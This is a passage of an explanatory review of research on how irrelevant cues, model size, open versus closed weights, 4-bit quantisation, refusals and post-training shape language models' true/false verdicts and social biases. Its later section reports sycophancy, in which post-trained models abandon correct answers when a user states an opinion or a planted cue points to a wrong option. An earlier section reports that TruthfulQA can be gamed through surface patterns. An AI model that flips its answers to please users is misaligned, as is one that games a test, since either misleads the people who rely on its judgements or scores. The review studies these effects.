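Two features of the test complicate the result. The researchers built 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which puts that model at a disadvantage. They also scored "No comment" and other uninformative replies as truthful, so a small model could do well by giving vague answers. The best model was truthful 58% of the time, but both truthful and informative only 21% of the time. But vagueness can't fully explain the trend, which also appeared when models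 chose from a fixed list of answers. In that version, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters was 12% less truthful than a model with 125 million.

The trend has since ended, at least on some versions of the test. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) revisited the benchmark after critics found a weakness in its answer lists, and reports that recent models appear to improve with size even before post-training. Developers may also target TruthfulQA, or questions like it, during post-training, so a high score need not mean that a model is truthful in general.

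Higher scores may also come from patterns in the answers. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) described simple rules that could reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The 2025 revision offers only two answers, so guessing would score 50%, but *Judging by the cover* showed that six surface features, such as the answer's length and number of negations, still identify the true answer 68.9% of the time. A larger model might exploit such patterns better without being less prone to popular falsehoods. TruthfulQA is therefore weak evidence for or against an effect of size in current models, and none of its versions tests whether an irrelevant cue changes a model's verdict.

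### Earlier answers in a conversation

A model's own previous answers can also affect its verdicts. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked 12 models to judge whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate, and whether a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier questions and answers. In each conversation, the earlier answers were 90% "yes", 90% "no", or evenly split.

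The average shift in Cohen's $d$, ignoring sign, was 0.34 for OpenAI's small GPT-4.1 Nano and 0.17 for the larger GPT-5.2. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, in order of increasing size, had shifts of 0.22, 0.18 and 0.17. These results fit the idea that larger models are harder to sway, but Temkit considers the differences between the Anthropic models too small to be conclusive. The two OpenAI models also belong to different generations, so they differ in more than size. Among Google's models, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted more than Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.27 versus 0.18), although Temkit collected much less data on these two.

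The small open-weight models differed more from one another than the large and small closed models did. Llama 3.2 3B scored −0.32, Qwen3.5 4B scored −0.08 (not statistically significant), and Qwen3 4B scored +0.19. These three models are nearly the same size, but their scores spanned almost the whole range found in the study.

The direction of these shifts is uncertain because the paper's definition of the score contradicts its interpretation. The average score was −0.113 after a mostly "no" history and +0.053 after a mostly "yes" history. By the definition, the negative score means that "no" became less likely and the positive score means that "yes" became more likely, so both histories pushed models towards "yes". Temkit, however, interprets the negative score as a move towards "no". A separate test measured the probabilities of GPT-4.1 Nano and Llama 3.2 3B on the code items and also found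 a shift towards "yes" after both histories. A model's overall score averages these positive and negative values, so a score near zero does not prove that earlier answers had little effect.

### Cognitive biases

Researchers have also tested language models for cognitive biases, the systematic errors that psychologists find in human judgement. In anchoring, for example, an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. In 2024 the largest study of these biases in language models, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues), found no clear relation between bias and model size. It gave 20 models 30,000 tests covering 30 biases. On a scale from 0 (no bias) to 1 (the maximum), the Llama models' average absolute scores were 0.32 at 1B, 0.37 at 3B, 0.35 at 8B, 0.41 at 70B and 0.37 at 405B. A program that chose answers at random scored 0.54,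 higher than any model, because random differences also raise an average of absolute values.

A larger study the following year found a relation, but only for some biases. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, tested 45 models on eight biases and collected over 2.8 million responses. Their resistance score is the share of responses that do not show the bias, so higher is better. Seven sizes of Qwen2.5 allow a comparison within one family:

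| Qwen2.5 size | Availability | Framing | Anchoring | Representativeness | Average of all eight biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.645 | 0.296 | 0.563 | 0.428 | 0.427 |
| 1.5B | 0.493 | 0.132 | 0.559 | 0.472 | 0.456 |
| 3B | 0.682 | 0.348 | 0.562 | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| 7B | 0.799 | 0.358 | 0.580 | 0.470 | 0.611 |
| 14B | 0.929 | 0.365 | 0.703 | 0.391 | 0.663 |
| 32B | 0.952 | 0.602 | 0.723 | 0.401 | 0.694 |
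| 72B | 0.980 | 0.558 | 0.761 | 0.405 | 0.694 |

Availability bias means judging an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, as when a friend's story about an emergency landing makes flying seem more dangerous than driving. Resistance to it rose from 0.645 to 0.980. Framing bias means reacting to how someone presents a fact, such as preferring a surgeon with an 83% success rate to one with an 11% death rate. Resistance to framing barely changed between 3B and 14B, then jumped at 32B.

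Resistance to representativeness bias did not improve with model size. In one test, the model reads a description of two people's clothes and has to say which of them is a therapist. The unbiased answer is that it could be either. Qwen2.5-72B resisted this bias slightly less often than the 0.5B model. Average resistance across all eight biases also stopped improving after 32B. Mistral-Small-24B had a higher average (0.776) than Qwen2.5-72B, which again suggests that a model's family can matter more than its size.

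Biases caused by a prompt's layout vary more regularly with model size. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) measured how strongly one family of models favoured the first answer in a list, the last answer, or the answer most common among the prompt's examples. All three biases were weaker in larger models and in instruction-tuned models.

### Gender in moral judgements

Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) reported in *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* that gender bias grows with size in Llama models. They took 908 short stories from three public datasets, paired each with a version that swapped the main character's gender, and asked models whether the character had acted morally. They based their conclusion on a prompt that asked for reasoning as well as a judgement. When the prompt asked only for a judgement, bias fell as size increased. The table gives the number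 of pairs in which models judged the two characters differently.

| Model | Judgement only | Judgement with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 265 | 94 |
| Llama 3 70B | 74 | 109 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 119 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 113 |

Bajaj and colleagues preferred the results with reasoning because they considered the smaller models unreliable without it. That is a fair reason to distrust the 265 mismatches from Llama 3 8B, but the reported increase with size then depends on the choice of prompt.

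The direction of bias hardly differed between the four Llama models. With the reasoning prompt, the female character received the more favourable judgement in 82% to 86% of their mismatches. Some mismatches may be reactions to the names rather than the gender. In a check on GPT-3.5, replacing a character's name with another of the same gender changed 12% to 14% of the judgements, compared with 24% of GPT-3.5-turbo's judgements when the gender was swapped.

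### Which cues show a size effect?

Larger models seem to do best when they can correct for a misleading cue with knowledge or a simple calculation. For example, a model can recall that flying is safer than driving, convert an 11% death rate into an 89% success rate, or compare two conflicting passages. Size helps less when the model should ignore a detail, such as a person's clothes or a speaker's gender. The investor descriptions in the financial benchmark are also details to ignore, so the improvements in availability and framing are not good evidence that size would reduce bias there.

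A small model can also appear unbiased because it doesn't use the cue at all. In the study by Knipper and colleagues, Llama 3.2 1B resisted anchoring more often (0.643) than the 3B and 8B Llama models (0.535 and 0.542), and almost as often as Llama 3.1 70B (0.664). Gemma 3 followed a similar pattern, with 0.651 at 1B, 0.559 at 4B and 0.613 at 12B. An anchor can mislead a model only if the model connects the number with the question. The smallest models may not make that connection, or they may give an unrelated answer, which the study's scoring also counts as resistance.

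Malberg and colleagues found the same thing in their anchoring test, where Llama 3.2 1B had a bias of 0.15 and the larger Llama models had biases between 0.40 and 0.64. But the 1B model failed to choose an answer in 33% of all tests, which is far too often to count its low score as good judgement. Checking whether a model responds to a cue that should affect its answer would expose this problem, as would the discernment check that OLMo-2 1B failed in AlDahoul and Zaki's work.

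If bias rises with size as models learn to use the cue, then falls as they learn when to ignore it, comparing only two sizes can show either trend. In the anchoring scores from Knipper and colleagues, bias increases from the 1B to the 3B Llama model but decreases from 8B to 70B.

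## Do open weights matter once size is taken into account?

Publishing a model's weights does not change its answers. GPT-4.1 would give the same verdicts if OpenAI released its weights. So when closed models deviate less than open-weight ones, some other difference between the two groups must be the cause.

Size is an obvious possible explanation for any difference between open-weight and closed models in the financial benchmark. The sizes of the six closed models are secret, but Liu and colleagues also tested 16 open-weight entries (some models appear twice, with and without reasoning), seven of which have fewer than 32 billion parameters. The table uses the published scores to show how far TRUE-class F1 moved from the baseline, on average, when prompts described a retail investor in Europe, Asia Pacific, mainland China, Australia or the United Arab Emirates.

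| Group | Entries | Average deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 6 | 0.09 | 0.04–0.13 |
| Open, 32B or larger | 9 | 0.09 | 0.04–0.19 |
| Open, smaller than 32B | 7 | 0.18 | 0.06–0.36 |

The larger open-weight models deviated about as much as the closed ones. Open models with at least 70B parameters averaged 0.10, which is no real difference from the closed models with 23 true claims. Qwen2.5-72B deviated as little as GPT-4.1 (both 0.04) and less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.13), although Claude's changes were all improvements. The small models' average depends partly on Qwen3-14B in reasoning mode, but it is still 0.16 without that model.

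### Other differences between the groups

The open and closed models also differ in release date. The open group in the financial benchmark includes Mixtral-8x7B, from December 2023, while the oldest closed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, came out in late 2024. The two steadiest models in the speaker-gender study, the open Qwen-3 14B and the closed GPT-4.1 Mini, both came out in April 2025 and are the newest of the six. Six models are too few to separate the effect of release date from that of size or training, but the pattern fits a general improvement over time at least as well as it fits an advantage for closed models.

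Developers may also spend very different amounts on post-training, and they rarely publish the figures. Companies that sell access to a model and companies that release weights to attract users both have a commercial reason to make their models' answers consistent.

The service around a closed model can also affect the results. A developer can add hidden instructions to each prompt or run a separate filter that blocks some answers. A researcher who sends a claim to such a service tests the whole system, whereas one who downloads the weights usually tests the model alone. Claude and Gemini, for example, refused most of the items in some of the benchmark's datasets. Liu and colleagues attributed this to safety restrictions, which could mean the model's own training or a filter. Open-weight models can also refuse. Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer in most cases, and Liu and colleagues left out its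 scenario results for the same reason.

An open-weight model can also run behind a service, and the researchers probably used a service for DeepSeek too. The benchmark's two DeepSeek entries, Chat and Reasoner, have the names that the company DeepSeek uses in its own service. The underlying model, DeepSeek-V3.2, has about 670 billion parameters. Even at four bits per parameter, it would need about 335 gigabytes of memory, more than the 320 gigabytes on the four graphics processors that the researchers used for open models. If they did use a service, "open" and "closed" do not even correspond to two ways of running a model.

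### Four-bit precision

In the speaker-gender study, Chalehchaleh and colleagues ran all five open-weight models in 4-bit precision on a single graphics processor, but used GPT-4.1 Mini through OpenAI's service, where outsiders cannot check the precision.

Developers usually release a model with 16 bits per parameter, enough for 65,536 different values. Quantisation stores each parameter in fewer bits, and four bits allow only 16 values. The simplest method divides the parameters into groups, chooses a scale $s$ for each group, and replaces each parameter $w$ with

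$$\hat{w} = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

where the rounded number is one of 16 integers, such as those from −8 to 7. With a scale of 0.01, a parameter of 0.0234 becomes 0.02. An 8B model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to a little over 4, so it fits on an ordinary gaming computer. The rounding errors slightly change the probabilities of True and False, which can reverse a close verdict. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to choose a rounding that does less damage.

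4-bit quantisation usually reduces accuracy only slightly. In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked models at different precisions to label statements True or False. One set contained 4,450 common-sense statements, many of them ambiguous or controversial. The table gives the percentage that some of the models judged correctly.

| Model | 16-bit | 4-bit, AWQ | 4-bit, GPTQ |
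|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 76.0 | 74.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.5 | 70.4 | 78.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.3 | 74.9 | not tested |
| Qwen2-72B | 86.8 | 84.3 | not tested |

Nine of the 11 4-bit versions in the study stayed within 2.5 points of the original, all except the AWQ versions of Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5-14B. The GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-14B lost nothing, so the quantisation method can matter more than the number of bits. Size made a clear difference at two bits. With the same quantisation method, accuracy on simple factual statements fell from 97% to 85% for Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 98% to 97% for the 70B model.

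Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, as it can when a cue is added. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models of up to 14B parameters with 50 quantised versions of them. On some tests of social bias, the overall score did not change significantly, yet 13–21% of the answers switched between biased and unbiased. The 21% figure comes from a conversation test judged by another model, which tends to report too many changes in some tests. The 13–14% figures come from multiple-choice tests, which need no judge.

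Quantising models to eight bits significantly changed about 2% of the overall bias scores, compared with 9–13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models had no consistent advantage. Quantisation also changed the models' ranking on the conversation test, moving Qwen2.5 3B from fifth place to first. A ranking of open and closed models could therefore depend on which version of the open model a researcher downloaded.

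Newer and larger models seem to tolerate moderate quantisation well. Ferrara (2026), in *QuantiBias*, asked Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B to continue articles that opened with a stereotype, and measured how often they challenged, corrected or declined it. Down to 4.0 bits per parameter, this rate stayed between 1.1 points below and 4.4 points above the full-precision level. At 2.8 bits and below, it fell by 25 to 54 points.

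Ferrara also found that the labels on quantised models understate their precision. The "4-bit" version of Qwen3.6-27B stores an average of 5.24 bits per parameter, because some parts of the model are kept at higher precision. This may be one reason Ferrara's results look milder than those of Hua and colleagues. Another may be that Ferrara sampled answers randomly, so they vary even without quantisation. For 9–13% of prompts in one set of requests, using Qwen versions labelled 4 to 8 bits changed whether any of five answers endorsed a stereotype, which is no more than chance alone would produce.

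Quantisation probably does not explain much of the instability in the speaker-gender study. The same 4-bit copy of a model judged the neutral, male and female versions of each statement, so rounding the weights could not by itself create a difference between them. It could make a model more sensitive to the title by leaving it less certain about many statements. But Hua and colleagues found that quantisation made some answers more certain and others less, and hardly changed the overall spread of uncertainty. Qwen-3 14B also ran in 4-bit precision and was still steadier than GPT-4.1 Mini. Repeating the test with the five open models at 16 bits would show how much quantisation contributed.

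### Refusals

When a model declines to judge some claims, it is scored only on the rest, which may be easier (a selection effect). Refusals can also remove whole models from a comparison. Liu and colleagues tested models on four further datasets written originally in English, Chinese or Bengali, but Claude and Gemini refused most of the items, so the published results omit them. The only closed models left were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini, both from OpenAI. Claude and Gemini are also missing from an extra test that described investors and company owners as atheists, European Muslims or Arab Christians.

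The largest study to report refusals alongside accuracy is *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* by Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025). It gave five models 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages and let them answer "true", "false" or "no verdict". GPT-4o's reported accuracy was 73.3%, but it gave no verdict on 43.0% of the claims. Since it answered only 57% of them, the accuracy figures must cover only the claims that each model answered. The last two columns below convert these figures into shares of all claims.

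| Model | Accuracy when answering | Declined | Right, of all claims | Wrong, of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (closed) | 73.3% | 43.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | 69.4% | 16.6% | 57.9% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 63.8% | 10.4% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (open) | 54.6% | 25.6% | 40.6% | 33.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B (open) | 53.4% | 36.7% | 33.8% | 29.5% |

The paper gives the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B as 62.7% in its introduction and 63.8% in its results, and the table uses the second figure. Llama 3.1 8B gave far more right answers than GPT-4o, but also twice as many wrong ones, so which is better depends on the use. A fact-checker with time to research the claims that GPT-4o declines to judge might prefer that model, since a wrong verdict can do more harm than no verdict.

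The gap in accuracy also depends on how GPT-4o would have handled the claims it declined. If both models had guessed at random on these claims, GPT-4o would have been right on 63.3% of all claims and Llama 3.1 8B on 62.4%. The gap would shrink from 9.5 points to 0.9. If GPT-4o had judged the declined claims as accurately as the others, its lead would remain.

A difference in post-training may explain why Llama 3.1 8B did well against the 70B model. Saju and colleagues list the 8B model under the name Meta gave its base model, without the "Instruct" that marks the assistant version. If the listing is accurate, the two models differ in post-training as well as size, and the 8B model had no training in when to decline. A later test on claims about recent events adds to the doubt about this comparison. A quantised Llama 3.1 8B on the researchers' own server was right 57.6% of the time, while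 a version run by Groq was right 61.1% of the time and declined more claims. Precision, post-training or something else in the set-up could explain the difference.

#### How refusals can hide a reaction to a cue

Refusing hard claims can lower a model's flip rate in the same way that it raises accuracy. Suppose that 600 claims are clear and 400 are hard, and that a cue flips 2% of verdicts on clear claims and 20% on hard ones. Two models both have these flip rates, but one refuses 300 of the hard claims.

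| | Answers everything | Declines 300 hard claims |
|---|---|---|
| Flips on clear claims | 12 of 600 | 12 of 600 |
| Flips on hard claims | 80 of 400 | 20 of 100 |
| Flip rate on answered claims | 9.2% | 4.6% |

The second model appears twice as steady, although the cue affects its verdicts just as much. Its flip rate on all 1,000 claims could be anywhere from 3.2%, if none of the missing verdicts would have flipped, to 33.2%, if all of them would have. The change in F1 has a similar limitation, because a claim that a model refuses both with and without the cue adds nothing to the deviation. If the cue makes a model refuse, F1 may change, but a flip rate that counts only True and False verdicts will not include that refusal.

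This example depends on the assumption that models decline mainly hard claims, and the evidence for that is mixed. In the study by Saju and colleagues, all five models were 10 to 19 points less accurate on claims stated as facts than on claims expressed as opinions, but they did not consistently decline the factual claims more often. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo declined 34.7% of claims from August 2024 to February 2025, about twice its earlier rate. These claims appeared well after its training data ended, so that data probably contained less information relevant to them.

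Missing answers matter less in the speaker-gender study. Chalehchaleh and colleagues dropped any statement for which a model gave an invalid answer with any title in any run. This removed 7.18% of the statements for Phi-4 14B and almost none for the other models. Phi-4's answers were inconsistent on about 21.6% of the remaining statements. With the dropped statements included, that share could be anywhere from 20.0% to 27.2%, and Phi-4 would still rank between Qwen-3 14B and Llama-3.2 3B.

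### What a fair comparison needs

The sizes of closed models are secret, so researchers cannot match open and closed models by parameter count. They can instead match them by capability, for example by choosing two with similar discernment. The two should also have similar release dates. The open model should run at the precision its developer released, and ideally also at 4-bit to show how much precision matters. To account for refusals, researchers can compare flip rates on the claims that both models answered both with and without the cue, and report the share of claims each model declined. Running the same open weights locally and through a service would show how much the service itself affects the results.

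A broad comparison of social bias meets some of these conditions. Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr (2026), in *Bias Similarity Measurement*, tested 30 models from the Llama, Gemma, GPT and Gemini families. One of their tests, BBQ, asks questions about social groups and offers "unknown" as an answer. In some questions the context settles the answer. In others it doesn't, and "unknown" is correct. The researchers measured the direction of bias as

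$$s = 2\,\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{not unknown}}} - 1$$

where $n_{\text{biased}}$ is the number of stereotypical answers and $n_{\text{not unknown}}$ the number of answers other than "unknown". For ambiguous questions they multiplied $s$ by the share of wrong answers. The table multiplies the scores by 100, so that 0 is neutral, 100 is fully stereotypical and −100 is fully anti-stereotypical.

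| Model | Weights | Ambiguous questions | Questions with a clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Open | 15.71 | 30.97 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Open | 5.83 | 8.62 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Open | 1.38 | 4.78 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Open | 0.15 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 0.07 | −1.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | −0.15 | −1.44 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 0.47 | 2.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | Closed | 0.21 | 1.10 |
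| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Closed | −4.17 | −5.54 |

The open-weight models of 12B and above scored as close to neutral as the two GPT models, and closer than Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 3B and 4B models scored clearly worse. In the financial benchmark, too, the small open models raised the average for the whole open group.

The scores average signed values for nine kinds of bias, so opposite biases can cancel out. Abstention also lowers the score for ambiguous questions. A model that answers "unknown" 95% of the time and gives a stereotypical answer the other 5% scores 5. A model that answers "unknown" half of the time and chooses the stereotype in 55% of its remaining answers also scores 5. When a second test offered no "unknown" option, GPT-4o mini, which had often abstained on BBQ, tended to choose women. Jeong and colleagues treat comparisons between developers as observational, because architecture,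 data and training all differ. The GPT models are also "mini" versions, so the result does not show that open models match OpenAI's largest ones.

In the financial misinformation benchmark, the closest match between an open-weight and a closed model is DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode and GPT-5 mini. Both reason before answering, and they were released within a few months of each other in 2025. Across the benchmark's eight datasets (the main set in four languages and the four further ones), DeepSeek averaged 85.7% accuracy and GPT-5 mini averaged 85.0%. An open-weight model had the highest accuracy on four of the datasets and tied for the highest on a fifth, although Liu and colleagues conclude that a notable gap remains between open and closed models.

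The two models differed more in how they responded to investors. In the five markets above, DeepSeek's TRUE-class F1 changed by 0.09 on average and GPT-5 mini's by 0.04. DeepSeek's score rose every time, by between 0.06 and 0.10, so its baseline may account for much of the deviation. Both developers have since released stronger models, so these figures describe the gap in late 2025.

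## Why do model families of similar size differ?

Phi-4 and Qwen-3 14B are about the same size, but Phi-4 changed its verdict when the speaker's job title changed on more than twice as many statements as Qwen-3 14B did. Models of the same size can differ in their base model, their post-training, or both. The effect of post-training is easiest to isolate when two developers start from the same base model.

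### Two assistants from one base model

Meta and the Allen Institute for AI each made an assistant from Llama 3.1 70B, so the two can be compared with the size and base model held constant. The data and methods used to make the institute's version, Tülu-3 70B, are public. AlDahoul and Zaki tested both assistants, along with four other families, in their audit of how posters' jobs affect models' judgements. The base and post-trained versions judged the same 1,792 claims, attributed to invented posters whose jobs, ages, origins and other details varied at random.

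The table shows how much post-training changed the job gap. This gap is the probability of False for lower-status posters (service workers and manual labourers) minus the probability for higher-status ones (accountants, executives and physicians), measured in probit units. A positive gap means that False was more probable for the lower-status posters. The prompt gave the job either in a short biography ("Line cook in Columbus") or as a labelled entry on a profile card ("Service worker").

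| Model | Post-training | Discernment, before and after | Change in job gap, biography | Change in job gap, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Meta | 0.85, 1.27 | −0.002 | +0.006 |
| Tülu-3 70B | Tülu-3 | 0.85, 1.40 | +0.021 | +0.032 |
| OLMo-2 32B | Based on Tülu-3 | 0.79, 1.46 | +0.023 | +0.001 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 3 27B | Each developer's own | Rose in all three | +0.003 to +0.012 | −0.015 to +0.014 |

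With the biography, the 95% interval, including the allowance for training drift, is +0.007 to +0.036 for Tülu-3 70B and +0.002 to +0.044 for OLMo-2 32B. OLMo-2 32B has a different base model but shares post-training data with Tülu-3. Discernment improved in every family, so the job gap was not caused by the models getting worse at judging claims.

The change in Tülu-3 70B is small in percentage points, at most 0.84. It would raise a probability of False from 50% to 50.8%, or from 90% to 90.4%.

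The two Llama-based assistants share a base, so its job gap cancels out when their changes from the base are compared, and the difference of 0.023 is also the difference between the finished assistants. If Meta's figure is about as uncertain as the figure for Tülu-3 70B, that difference is a little more than twice its standard error, so it is probably real.

There is less evidence that the other developers' recipes avoid the effect. Two of the three models from Alibaba, Mistral and Google changed by +0.011 and +0.012. Neither change is clearly different from zero, but both are within the interval for Tülu-3 70B. The effect also depends on how the prompt presents the job. It disappeared in OLMo-2 32B when the job was on a card.

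Base models matter too, at least for other cues. AlDahoul and Zaki compared how models judged 552 politically neutral claims when the posters called themselves proud Democrats or proud Republicans. Post-training made both Llama-based assistants more inclined to judge the Republicans' posts false, by 0.021 units with Meta's recipe and 0.064 with Tülu-3. Post-training moved OLMo-2 32B in the opposite direction, by 0.024. The direction of the change therefore followed the base model, though its size differed threefold between the two Llama recipes.

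#### How well does the result replicate?

The job effect in OLMo-2 32B appeared in three runs, but the estimate shrank with each repeat. It was +0.043 (interval +0.023 to +0.067) on the first 1,000 claims, +0.033 (+0.008 to +0.059) on 792 new ones, and +0.023 in the comparison of six families. The first figure is probably too high, because the researchers singled out the 32B model after seeing that result. The comparison of families reused the claims from both earlier runs with new posters, so the run on 792 new claims is the more independent check.

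Medical expertise does not explain the effect, although a physician's post about health might reasonably deserve more trust than a line cook's. On the 792 claims, the change was about the same against accountants (+0.035), executives (+0.031) and physicians (+0.034), and it was also +0.031 on claims unrelated to health.

### What post-training changed inside OLMo-2 32B

Training could give a model a job gap by making the job more prominent in the model's internal calculations or by changing how the job affects the answer. AlDahoul and Zaki found evidence for the second explanation.

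As a model processes a prompt, each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word. The final list at the last position determines the probabilities of the next word, which here is True or False. Mathematically, such a list is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a change to the prompt moves the point in some direction. The researchers used these directions as follows:

1. They showed the model the same poster and claim with two lower-status jobs and two higher-status ones. The average difference between the resulting lists is the status direction.
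2. They showed it true and false claims without a poster. The average difference between those lists is the truth direction, which points towards "false".
3. They measured the angle between the two directions by its cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.
4. On a separate half of the claims, they artificially moved the list along the status direction and recorded how the probability of False changed. For comparison, they did the same with random directions.

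A simple classifier could identify the poster's job from the lists almost perfectly at every stage of training. The status direction did not get longer and pointed largely the same way, with a cosine of 0.69 to 0.76 between the base and trained versions in the deep layers. So the model represented the job about equally well before and after training.

The relation between the job and falsehood changed. In the base model's deep layers, the cosine between the status and truth directions was −0.24, so a lower-status job moved the list slightly away from "false". After post-training, this opposition was gone. Artificially moving the list by the average difference between the jobs changed the base model's answers by −0.0097 probit units, close to its actual job gap of −0.0092. In the final model, the same procedure changed the answers by +0.0116, compared with an actual gap of +0.0137.

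More than four-fifths of this reversal happened during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example conversations. The job gap went from −0.009 to +0.010 during this stage and ended at +0.014. Later stages, which included training on preferences between answers, mainly strengthened the effect of the status direction. The change was more gradual in Tülu-3 70B, where the job gap was +0.012 after supervised fine-tuning, +0.016 after preference training and +0.021 at the end.

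The researchers did not initially predict this mechanism. In a first run on 400 claims, their planned test narrowly failed because the strongest random direction had a slightly larger effect than the status direction (a score of 2.81 against 2.79). But that run revealed the reversal. They then fixed new predictions, including which layers to examine, and all of them held on 400 new claims. Moving a list along a direction shows only that the direction can change answers. The researchers have not yet removed the direction to test whether the model depends on it.

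#### Fewer lenient verdicts

The bias is milder in the final verdicts than in the probabilities. When the base model gave different verdicts to two versions of a poster, it more often favoured the lower-status one, with a net difference of 0.9 percentage points in the share of False verdicts (interval 0.3 to 1.6). After training, the flips in the two directions almost balanced. Someone who saw only the True or False verdicts would conclude that post-training had removed a slight leniency towards lower-status posters, and would miss the suspicion that replaced it, which appears only in the probabilities.

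#### The search for a cause in the training data

The Tülu-3 recipe is public, so AlDahoul and Zaki could search the 866,138 conversations in OLMo-2 32B's supervised fine-tuning data. Lower-status jobs appeared in 0.43% of user messages and professional jobs in 3.11%. Claims accompanied by a named job were rare (57 for lower-status jobs and 809 for professional ones), and most were reading exercises. No source of conversations consistently paired lower-status jobs with replies that expressed doubt.

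The researchers also used the model's own directions to look for subtler patterns in 17,067 conversations and found none, but this method worked poorly on long conversations. The cause may be spread thinly over many examples. Retraining the model with and without particular data would be a better test.

### Size within a recipe and within a company

Among the OLMo-2 models, only the largest of the three main sizes developed the job gap. The 7B model showed no consistent change, and the 13B model failed the positive control. Of the two models with usable results, the larger was more biased, the opposite of the pattern Liu and colleagues reported. But two models are not enough to establish a trend.

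Bias also shows no consistent relationship with size across the seven commercial models. On 10 October 2026, AlDahoul and Zaki sent each model 800 claims, with four posters per claim and four jobs per poster. A negative gap means the model was more lenient towards lower-status posters.

| Model | Job gap, points on a 0–100 rating | 95% interval | Difference in False verdicts, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
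| Claude Opus 5 | −0.14 | −0.42 to +0.14 | −0.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −0.12 | −0.36 to +0.12 | −0.81 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.62 | −0.95 to −0.29 | −1.07 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.71 | −1.45 to −0.01 | −0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.20 | −0.67 to +0.28 | −0.36 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.08 | −0.44 to +0.60 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.024 (probit units) | −0.042 to −0.007 | −0.44 |

No model was detectably more suspicious of lower-status posters. Only Haiku 4.5 was clearly more lenient towards them after the intervals were widened to correct for testing seven models.

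Haiku 4.5, which belongs to the smallest type of Claude model, has a larger gap than Opus 5. If the two estimates are independent, the difference is 0.48 points, with an interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.91. Haiku 4.5 is also from an earlier generation than Opus 5, so this difference could come from training as well as size. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 has a larger estimated gap than the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, but the difference of 0.51 points has an interval from about −0.35 to +1.37, so it could easily be chance.

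### Stronger cues

A poster's job is a weak cue, and OLMo-2 32B gave about 98% of the paired posters the same verdict. Post-training can have a much larger effect on how models respond to cues that suggest a particular answer. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven such cues on multiple-choice questions. In one, the user says they think the answer is C. Others add an irrelevant fact that points to a wrong option, worked examples with wrong answers, or an invented earlier reply in which the model chose a wrong option.

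Researchers tested base and post-trained models from five families, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted how often a model answered correctly without a cue but chose a wrong option when the cue suggested it.

| Family | Flips, base model | Flips, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
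| Qwen2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These are counts, so a base model that answers few questions correctly has fewer correct answers that can flip. That does not explain the low count for OLMo-2 7B. Its 280 flips were 5.3% of its correct answers, which implies that it had about 5,300. After supervised fine-tuning, its flip rate was 57.7%. The job gap in OLMo-2 32B also reversed at this stage, but two models from one family are not enough to show a general pattern.

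Qwen2.5 is an exception because its base model already followed the cues and post-training reduced the number of flips. Gupta and colleagues point out that Alibaba used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter the base model's training data and write some of it. Some effects of post-training may have entered the base model through that data, but comparing finished models cannot test this.

The post-trained models followed all seven cues, but only the user's stated opinion resembles an instruction. Training in following instructions might explain why they followed that cue, because an assistant has to use what people tell it, but it does not readily explain the other six. Gupta and colleagues do not rule out a broader change in how models use context.

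The families also represent the cues differently. The researchers found an internal direction for each cue, much as AlDahoul and Zaki did for jobs. For one group of four cues, the average cosine between the directions was 0.63 in Qwen2.5 but 0.07 in Llama 3.1. Training Qwen to respond less to one of these cues might therefore also affect its response to the others, while the same training might not have this effect in Llama.

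### The developer's country

Post-training may also explain why some families favour particular countries. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared base and post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from seven families. Each model read short descriptions of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The study also asked which had acted less justifiably, swapped the order of the countries, and gave each country both roles in the dispute.

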